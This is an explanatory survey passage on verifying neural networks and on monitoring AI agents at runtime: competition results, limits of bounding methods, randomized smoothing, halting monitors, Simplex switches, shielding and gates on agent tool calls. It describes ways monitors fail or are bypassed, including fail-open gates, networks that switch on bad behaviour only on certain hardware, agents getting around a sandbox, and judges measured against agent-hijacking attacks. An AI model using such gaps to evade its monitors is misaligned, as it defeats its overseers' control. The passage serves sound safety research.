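| PyRAT | 1,586 (47.0%) | 1,093 (32.4%) | 694 (20.6%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 (48.6%) | 998 (29.6%) | 642 (19.0%) | 94 |

The table ranks the tools by final score, which weights all benchmarks equally. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. Vibecheck came second, although a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

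The penalties cover only errors that the organizers could detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, for example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been better, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the tasks for which they could find a counterexample, so false proofs would probably have gone undetected. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

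The best tools now solve every task in several benchmarks. Three tools solved all 186 tasks on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where 139 of the specifications hold and 47 do not. Four tools solved all 100 tasks based on logical formulas with up to 100 variables. The networks in these tasks are similar to those used in the proofs of NP-completeness.

Some proofs cover every state of a small system within set bounds. One benchmark, cersyve, combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a learned function that marks some states as safe. The specification requires that marked states meet the safety constraints and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. This is an invariant, so a proof covers runs of any length. The best tools proved 6 of the 12 tasks and refuted the other 6. These systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have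 at most about 4,000 parameters.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. Some of these let only a single pixel change, which tends to leave few ReLUs undecided. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters but were much harder to verify, partly because the designers had removed the easy tasks.

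Progress since the previous year was uneven. The next table compares the share of tasks that α,β-CROWN settled in 2026 with the results that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each benchmark had the same number of tasks in both years, but some tasks changed, so small differences mean little.

| Benchmark | Tasks | 2025 | 2026 |
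|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Electricity grid | 69 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Object detection | 72 | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 95.6% | 80.0% |

The traffic-sign results consist entirely of counterexamples. No tool proved a single specification on that benchmark in either year.

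### How far this is from language models

The largest open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters or more, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers. Attention makes bounds looser because it multiplies uncertain values by each other. For example, if p and q both lie in [−1, 1], a linear upper bound on pq must be at least 1 at p = q = 1 and at p = q = −1. It must therefore also be at least 1 at the midpoint, p = q = 0, where the product is 0. Later layers can magnify such errors.

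The specifications are also far narrower than a claim about every prompt. Many concern local robustness, which requires the network's label to stay the same under small changes to one chosen picture, whether or not that label is right. The benchmark closest to a chatbot, safeNLP, uses two small networks with 128 hidden units each. One classifies questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other classifies medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network receives 30 of them.

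safeNLP represents several rewordings of each sentence, all with the same meaning, as points and draws the smallest box around them. The specification requires the network to put every point in the box in the same class as the original sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 tasks, proving the specification in 418 and refuting it in 662.

A proof of this kind covers the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may produce a point outside the box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it may not correspond to any sentence.

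### Limits of intervals and lines

Better bounding lines can't remove the need for splitting. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues studied methods that enclose each ReLU separately in a convex region (one without dents or holes). Intervals and CROWN are both such methods. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds any such method could give for a range of networks. These bounds were only slightly better than those of existing fast methods, and a large gap remained between what the methods could prove and what attacks could refute.

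The bounds also depend on the network's weights, so two networks that compute the same function can get different bounds. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theorem that extends universal approximation to interval analysis. For any continuous function on a bounded range, there is a ReLU network that approximates it closely and for which interval analysis gives nearly exact bounds. However, the known construction probably needs an exponentially large network, and the theorem doesn't help with a network that has already been trained.

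Exact bounds are harder to get. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, intervals fail to prove some true specification about those points. This is compatible with the approximation theorem, because a different network may allow a proof of that specification, though intervals will then fail to prove another. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader and colleagues, 2024) extends the study to lines and other ways of enclosing one ReLU at a time. It proves that no ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers and get exact bounds from these methods on every input range. The loose bound of 1.5 is therefore not just a result of Bollig's choice of weights. Splitting avoids this limit but adds more cases to check.

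### Training networks to be easier to verify

Since the bounds depend on the weights, a developer can train a network to have tighter bounds. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output on each example. Certified training adjusts them to improve the worst output that the bounds allow when the example changes by up to some tolerance. This favors weights that give tight bounds, and usually leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. It also restricts what the network can learn, so most recent methods combine the worst-case goal with one closer to that of ordinary training.

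Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures per network. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within the tolerance alters the label. The table shows four of the networks, with tolerances in brightness levels out of 255.

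| Pictures | Tolerance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks with ordinary training label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so requiring a tolerance of even two brightness levels lowers accuracy by over ten percentage points, and a tolerance of eight levels lowers it by nearly forty. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, partly because the verifier timed out on it more often. If all the timed-out claims were true, the wide network would reach 74.6%, slightly more than the standard network's 72.6%.

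The drawback is easier to accept for a small controller with few inputs than for a general-purpose model. Certified training also needs a specification before training begins, and nobody has one for language models that covers most of what developers want.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's layers at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to a picture many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy and return the most common label. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

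R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible classifier. Changing the picture by a vector of length d shifts all its noisy copies by the same vector. The label loses the most probability if the classifier returns it only on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. For any other classifier starting from the same p, the label's probability stays at least this high, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture.

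Nobody knows p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a one in a thousand chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they certified 49% of test pictures as correctly labeled under all changes of length less than 0.5. Each picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them shifts each value by only a third of a brightness level.

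The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer has to deploy that version, which needs many runs for every answer and is usually less accurate than the original network. Text has no direct equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, though some versions of the method replace or delete random words.

For language models, *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a reply meets a specification. It notes that sound verification of such models is generally considered infeasible because of their size, so it examines possible replies instead of the model's layers. Starting from a prompt, the method repeatedly extends an unfinished reply by one token and uses the model's probabilities to track how likely each partial reply is. Suppose acceptable finished replies have a total probability of 62%, replies that have already violated the specification have 8%, and the remaining unfinished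 replies have 30%. The probability of an acceptable reply is then between 62% and 92%.

Unlike an estimate from sampled replies, this interval cannot be wrong, apart from rounding errors. The method extends the most likely unfinished reply first, and *BEAVER* proves that no method can resolve every reply above a given probability with fewer runs of the network. But the interval applies only to the prompts analyzed, and the method requires a specification that a machine can check on a reply.

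### Proofs about real numbers and networks on real hardware

Most verifiers prove claims about exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the subtraction is done first, but 0 if the addition is done first. This is because the available numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 rounds back to 100,000,000.

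Rounding has already changed rankings in the competition, though not the overall winner. In 2025, the organizers of VNN-COMP found that some counterexamples violated the specification on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding errors and one with a tolerance of a millionth. With no tolerance, a tool called NNV came first on CIFAR-100, with 190 proofs and no penalties. With the tolerance, other tools' counterexamples contradicted 19 of these proofs, and NNV came last.

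A tolerance also changes the specification, so a verifier could correctly prove the original claim while another tool finds a "counterexample" that violates only the relaxed version. In 2026, the organizers required the input of every counterexample to meet the specification's conditions exactly, and ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. A counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if the resulting output violated the specification without any tolerance. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it avoided a penalty, but the other tool's proof was not overruled. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the reference software also rounds, so the rule makes verdicts reproducible but doesn't show which borderline verdicts are correct in exact arithmetic.

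Attackers can exploit the gap. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect how the hardware orders or rounds its operations. A calculation like the one with 100,000,000 can switch on bad behavior in one environment and not in another. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but this only makes their bounds correct for the exact network, not necessarily for what a particular chip computes.

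One response is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and none on the rest. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

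Some of the failures such tools need to find occur even in single functions. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, which divides x by 1 + |x|, never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Manino and colleagues checked 58 properties of standard functions such as sine and logarithm on every possible 32-bit input, and 16 failed. Checking every input is possible for a function of one number, which has about 4.3 billion inputs, but adding a second input number squares that total.

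A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger claim than necessary, such as y ≤ 0.99 when the requirement is y ≤ 1. This works if the developer can also prove that rounding changes the output by less than 0.01 on the hardware in use. The two-ReLU network needs hardly any margin, but errors can grow through many layers, and a large model may run on several kinds of chip that order their operations differently.

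### Proofs from understanding a network

CROWN and similar tools follow the same procedure on every network, regardless of what it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to explain which algorithm a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to write shorter proofs.

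"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. In the main version, the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, and the transformer has one attention layer with a single head. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy, which averaged about 99.9%. Trying every input also proves that accuracy, but the proof is long, and each additional number in the input makes it 64 times longer.

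The shorter proofs rely on how these transformers work. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and then raises the score of whatever number it attends to. The proof can therefore check only combinations of the largest number, the last number in the input and one competing number, and assume the worst about the rest. There are at most 64³ such triples, or about 262,000. This kind of proof guaranteed an average accuracy of about 98%.

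Proofs that avoided checking all the triples were shorter still, but their bounds were weaker. One guaranteed only about 83% for the same transformers. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the transformer, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of similar length.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. Replacing a table of weights with a simple pattern leaves small differences with no apparent structure. A short proof can't include a check of each difference, so it has to use a bound that holds even if they all push the output in the wrong direction. Suppose 32 differences each lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If they vary independently, their sum will usually be within a few tenths of zero, but the worst-case bound is 3.2. These bounds grow as they pass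 through the network, even when the actual errors mostly cancel.

Later work applied the approach to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned how to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee, which suggests that they left out something important. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the ReLU layer of a transformer that adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They showed that each ReLU contributes roughly one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, which let them bound the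 whole layer's error without checking it on every input.

These proofs guarantee accuracy over all inputs taken together, so a bound of 98% still allows the transformer to be wrong on 2% of them. To guarantee before deployment that some output never occurs, a proof would have to show that the claim holds for every input. The networks were small enough for a computer to try every input, so the explanations saved time but weren't necessary for a proof. Trying every input is impossible for a language model, and a short proof would have to account for nearly everything in the weights that could affect the claim, including parts with no known pattern.

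## Monitoring a system while it runs

A runtime monitor watches a running system and can block or replace its actions, so a developer can control what happens to a network's outputs without proving anything about the network. Suppose a coding assistant can delete files only by sending a request to a monitor, a small program that refuses any request for a file outside the project folder. To prove that the assistant and monitor together never delete an outside file, a developer has to show that the monitor compares locations correctly and that no deletion can bypass it, but doesn't need any facts about the network.

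Monitoring also avoids the halting problem, because a monitor doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever try to delete an outside file. It lets the program run and blocks the deletion if the program attempts it. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the monitor changes the program's execution instead of classifying the program. But the monitor must stay in place for as long as the system runs, and the developer may learn only after months of use that the system attempts something forbidden.

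### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers monitors that watch each step of a program and halt it just before a step that would break a rule. He proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, the requirements that some bad event never happens. His argument starts from what the monitor can observe:

- The monitor sees only one run. It therefore can't enforce a rule that compares runs, such as the rule that a report must read the same whichever of two secrets the program holds.
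- The monitor can't see the future. If a run is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor must stop it, even if the program would have put things right later, because the program might also end there.
- The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps, so every violation has to show in some finite beginning of the run.

Any rule that fits these limits is a safety property. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor for it has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, and if the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

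Such a rule is meant to keep the contents of files from leaking. Determining whether a program leaks anything requires comparing different runs of it, so no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the requirement that nothing leaks. It can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees nothing leaks, but that rule also stops harmless programs, such as one that reads a help file and then sends an unrelated message.

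Monitors that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. For example, they cannot guarantee that a system answers every request within ten seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts. They can enforce a limit of 1,000 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps, though the user still gets no answer. Related research on monitorability examines which properties of a single run can be established or refuted from a finite record.

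| Requirement | Can a finite record show a violation? | Can it show compliance? | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deletes an outside file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sends no message after reading a file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventually answers this request | No | Yes | No |
| Eventually answers every request | No | No | No |
| Answers every request within 1,000 steps | Yes | No | Yes |
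| Answers every request within ten seconds | Yes | No | No |

To enforce a rule, a monitor must also see every relevant step and be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. A coding assistant might delete a file with its own file tool, with a system command or through a script it has written. A monitor on the file tool alone would miss the other two, so the check belongs in the operating system, which carries out all three. A proof about a monitor gives no assurance if the system can get around the monitor, as OpenAI's agents got around their sandbox in July 2026.

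### Computability and monitors that change actions

A monitor has to decide after each step whether the run so far is acceptable, so a computer must be able to decide this for every finite run. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider show in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that a checker that accepts or rejects programs before they run can enforce exactly the decidable rules. They also show that a monitor can enforce only rules for which some procedure eventually detects every program that breaks them. One such rule is that a program never writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. No algorithm can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program obeys this rule, but a monitor can block the write.

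Some rules are impossible to enforce even though their violations can be confirmed. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a shared resource to one program at a time and can't take it back by force. When a program reports that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. The service should accept the report only if the program will never use the resource again, and no procedure can determine this for every program. A monitor could watch for the program to use the resource again, but by then two programs would be using it at once.

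A monitor's own actions can also break a rule. A monitor that can only terminate a program can't enforce the rule that the program must write a log entry before it terminates. Hamlen and colleagues therefore require that the rule hold for the program and the monitor together.

Changing what a program sees or does can enforce rules that halting it cannot. For example, suppose a file's existence must stay secret, so a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not in its directory. Deciding whether a program obeys this rule is as hard as deciding whether two programs always behave alike, so no halting monitor can enforce it. But an engineer can modify the program so that every directory listing it requests leaves out the secret file. The engineer doesn't need to determine whether the original program obeys the rule, because a program that would have ignored the file behaves as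 before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer sees it.

A monitor can also hold actions back and release them later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) discusses the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This rule is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still come. Edit automata, a theoretical model of monitors that can suppress and insert actions, can enforce it. They keep each payment in a queue until the program issues the confirmation and then release both, so an unconfirmed payment is never sent.

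This technique is less useful for AI agents. An agent usually waits for the result of one action before it chooses the next, so an agent whose payment is still in the queue may never go on to confirm it. If the monitor instead returns a made-up result to keep the agent going, it must be able to make that result true later.

### The Simplex design

For a machine in motion, halting the controller can be worse than letting it continue. Control engineers use the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. It has three parts:

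1. A high-performance controller that nobody has verified, which may be a neural network.
2. A simple controller with a proof that it keeps the system safe from certain starting states.
3. A switch that hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves those states.

Engineers have applied the design to flight control and spacecraft. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit what the learned controller is allowed to do rather than verify the controller itself.

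The hard part is the timing of the switch. Take a car that approaches a wall at speed v under a learned controller. The simple controller only brakes, which slows the car by b meters per second every second. The switch checks the situation ten times a second, and the brakes need another 0.4 seconds to take effect. In the worst case, then, T = 0.5 seconds pass between one check and the start of braking, and the learned controller may be accelerating at a rate of up to a for all of that time. The switch can leave the learned controller in charge until the next check only if the distance to the wall is at least

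vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. The table uses a = 2 meters per second squared.

| Speed (m/s) | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 10.3 | 44.1 | 54.4 |
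| 30 | 0.5 | 5 | 15.3 | 96.1 | 111.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.3 | 52.9 | 85.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 88.2 | 98.5 |

A car at 20 meters per second therefore needs 54.4 meters. With that much room, it can still stop even if the learned controller accelerates towards the wall for the next half second. At the following check, the switch either detects enough distance again or brakes in time. The car's ability to stop before the wall is thus an invariant, and the proof relies on only one fact about the learned controller, the limit on its acceleration. A switch that triggered only when the wall was 10 meters away would be useless, because at a steady 20 meters per second the car would cover 8 of those meters before the brakes took effect and hit the wall at about 19.5 meters per second.

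The last two rows show how the guarantee depends on its assumptions. If a person has to approve the switch and needs an extra second, the car must start braking about 31 meters earlier. If the road is wet and the brakes are half as strong as the proof assumes, a switch set to 54.4 meters may let the car hit the wall at about 15 meters per second.

The proof also assumes that the switch receives an accurate distance. If the distance comes from a neural network that interprets camera images, the guarantee depends on that network's accuracy. Engineers often protect against faults with duplicate parts, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that this works poorly for learned components, which tend to have the same faults. Using a different kind of sensor or algorithm for the check makes shared faults less likely.

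Braking is a convenient fallback because a stationary car is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its simple controller must bring it back to steady flight from wherever the learned one has taken it. Engineers call the set of states from which a controller can do this its region of attraction. The learned controller may operate only inside the part of this region that someone has proved, so it has little freedom if the proof covers only a small part. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region for mobile robots by choosing among several simple controllers as conditions change. In their tests, the robots stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when the main controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

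### Shielding in reinforcement learning

For many systems, a computer can work out when the switch must act. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try dangerous actions while learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a monitor called a shield from a safety property and a model of how the environment can respond to each action. The model can be crude, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

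One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter flows out every second, and 1 to 2 liters flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters while nothing flows out. If the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters, because once the valve closes, 3 liters could flow out before it can reopen.

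A computer finds these limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. It first marks every state that violates the safety property as lost. It then also marks as lost every state in which, whichever action the agent takes, the environment can move the system to a lost state. It repeats this step until it finds no more such states, which always happens because the model has a finite number of states (602 for the tank). The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system out of the lost states whatever the environment does. It therefore blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model.

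Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulated environments:

| Environment | Requirement | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Two grid worlds | Don't hit walls or another robot; in one, don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and often faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | Don't hit a wall | No crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
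| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and not too early without rescued divers | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | Keep the level and valve within limits | The best strategy in much less time |

Computing each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less. The shield does not depend on how the agent learns or how large its network is. But it has to stay in place after training, because when it replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the agent may never learn to avoid the dangerous action and may even come to rely on the replacement.

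The main weakness is that the guarantee no longer applies if the environment does something the model doesn't allow. An exact model is available for video games because the game is itself a program. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best agents of the time violated most of them. They then built a shield that ran the game a limited number of steps ahead before each action. It made the agents safer, but it can miss a disaster that is already unavoidable but lies beyond those steps.

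Researchers have recently tried to make models easier to obtain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates them automatically for a family of grid worlds, so the user doesn't have to write or read one. Its shields cap the probability of an accident at a level the user chooses. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software estimates the environment's probabilities while the agent trains and updates the shield as the estimates improve. The user doesn't need a model in advance, but the shield is only as good as the current estimates, and the researchers count the unsafe episodes that still occur.

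Nobody has a comparable model of the users and web pages that a language-model agent will meet, but some rules can be enforced without one. A monitor can enforce a rule against deleting files by refusing when the agent requests a deletion, because deleting a file is itself one of the agent's actions. The tank's shield needs a model to predict overflows because they are a consequence of opening the valve.

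### Rule-based gates on tool calls

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests for software to do something, such as delete a file or send an email. Each call has a name and arguments, so ordinary code can inspect it. A gate is a monitor that examines each call before the software carries it out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a fixed function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current contents of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". If the gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that has a third option, asking the user. A sandbox underneath separately restricts system commands and file access.

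Gates can make agents more useful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested four hand-written gates on simulated airline customer service, where an agent may, for example, cancel a booking only under certain conditions. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 42.0% of tasks correctly with the gates, up from 29.6% without them. Most of the improvement came from the gate that checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation.

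These gates don't provide a guarantee, however, because they are "fail-open", meaning the call goes through if a gate crashes. The designers chose this to avoid blocking valid calls by mistake. A developer who wants a guarantee has to block the call when a gate crashes.

Ray proves exactly which rules a gate can enforce on an agent's actions. Because tool calls are often irreversible, the gate must decide on each one before it happens. It must also be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes an action as long as the agent complies. A deterministic gate can meet these conditions if and only if the rule is a safety property that some behavior satisfies, and the gate can tell from the history of actions whether the next one would break it.

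One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and blocks exactly those actions that would break the rule. Blocking is always an option because an action that never happens can't violate a safety property. The earlier rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation illustrates the other direction. If an agent keeps making payments forever and never confirms any, the confirmations could still come at every point, so a transparent gate has to allow each payment, and the endless run breaks the rule.

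Ray illustrates the result with an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

- It never sends personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a set total per day.
- It sends nothing after the user has withdrawn permission.

A gate can enforce the daily limit by keeping a running total for each recipient. With a limit of $1,000, it would allow transfers of $600 and $300 to the same recipient, block a further $200 and still allow $100. To enforce the rule about withdrawn permission, it only needs to record whether permission has been withdrawn. But the rule about personal information depends on what an email means, so the gate can enforce it only if something else reliably determines whether the email contains personal information. Ray expects the gate to rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

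People can also make mistakes when they write the rules. *Tether* (2026) tests agents under a policy of 24 rules with many lists of exceptions, long enough that an error could go unnoticed. Its developers therefore stated seven safety properties that the policy should ensure, and used a language model to write a proof in Lean that every sequence of actions the policy allows has all seven. The proof uses induction on the length of the sequence, so it covers sessions of any length and any agent. It is about a simplified description of the actions, so it applies to the real computer only if that description matches what happens there.

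Such checks are possible only if the language for writing rules is limited. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero, no procedure can determine for every set of rules whether it ever blocks anything. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so answering this question would require solving the halting problem. The question is decidable for a more limited language in which counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. This language can still express daily limits and withdrawn permission.

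### Writing outside a folder and misleading a user

A gate is very well suited to a requirement like "never writes outside this folder." Nobody has a formula for requirements like "never misleads the user," and monitoring doesn't supply one. *NOMOS*, which turns written company policies into gates, covers only policies about tool calls, not those about what an agent may say.

A monitor can extend a guarantee to a learned system only if the bad event is observable, a decidable rule can recognize it, there is enough time to act, and a safe fallback exists. The table applies these conditions to the two requirements and to the braking example.

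| Condition | Never writes outside the folder | Never hits the wall | Never misleads the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable event | The request to write and the file's location | Speed and distance, if the sensors are right | The message, but not what the user will conclude from it |
| Decidable rule | Is the location inside the folder? | Is the distance at least the calculated minimum? | None known |
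| Time to act | Before the operating system writes the file | Only if the switch acts early enough | Before the software sends the message |
| Safe fallback | Refuse the request | Brake | Often none |

A monitor that falls back on blocking actions can cause problems that are easy to overlook. Blocking a file write leaves the disk unchanged, but withholding a message can mislead the user. If a backup fails and the monitor blocks an unclear report about it, the user may assume the backup succeeded. Ray's theorem relies on the assumption that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world, which is false in this case.

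A developer can enforce a narrow rule, such as letting the assistant display a "backup complete" notice only if the backup program has recorded a success. This prevents false notices, provided the record is accurate. But the assistant could still give the wrong impression in ordinary text, and each other kind of claim would need its own rule and reliable record.

Some rules can also depend on how information moves from one action to the next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that records which events influenced which others, even across several agents. A rule can then forbid sending anything derived from a confidential file, and enforcing it doesn't require interpreting the text. This rule resembles Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, but it blocks fewer harmless messages.

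### Learned monitors

When no rule is available, developers often use a second neural network as the monitor. It scores how dangerous each proposed action is, and the software blocks actions that score above a threshold. A learned monitor can apply vague requirements such as "don't send personal information" and catch many failures that nobody wrote a rule for.

However, a guarantee about the combined system now requires proving that the monitor scores every forbidden action above the threshold. Whether any forbidden action can get a low score is a reachability question about a neural network, so it raises all the difficulties of verifying the original network. The monitor may be smaller and easier to analyze, but a verifier would still need a precise definition of "forbidden", and the developer chose a learned monitor because there wasn't one. Ray also notes that filtering text by its meaning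 is undecidable in general.

Ray measured how far learned judges are from such a guarantee. He gave 23 of them 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack agents. The instructions comprised 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Depending on the judge, the chance that it scored a random attack higher than a random request was between 66% and 86%. He then set thresholds to limit the share of attacks that each judge missed. When the limit was 5%, the only threshold that qualified for each judge blocked every instruction. When the limit was 10%, Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The judges saw only short instructions without context, and the set of attacks was small, so stronger models with more information could do much better.

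Small error rates also add up over a session. If a monitor misses each forbidden action with probability 1%, independently of the others, an agent that attempts 100 of them gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting the chance of missing each violation to 0.1% is enough to keep the risk for a session of 50 actions below 5%.

In another experiment, Ray ran a small agent, with and without learned gates, on 949 tasks in which an attacker tried to hijack it. The table labels each gate with its number of parameters.

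| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller gate prevented most attacks, but largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger gate interfered much less, and its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

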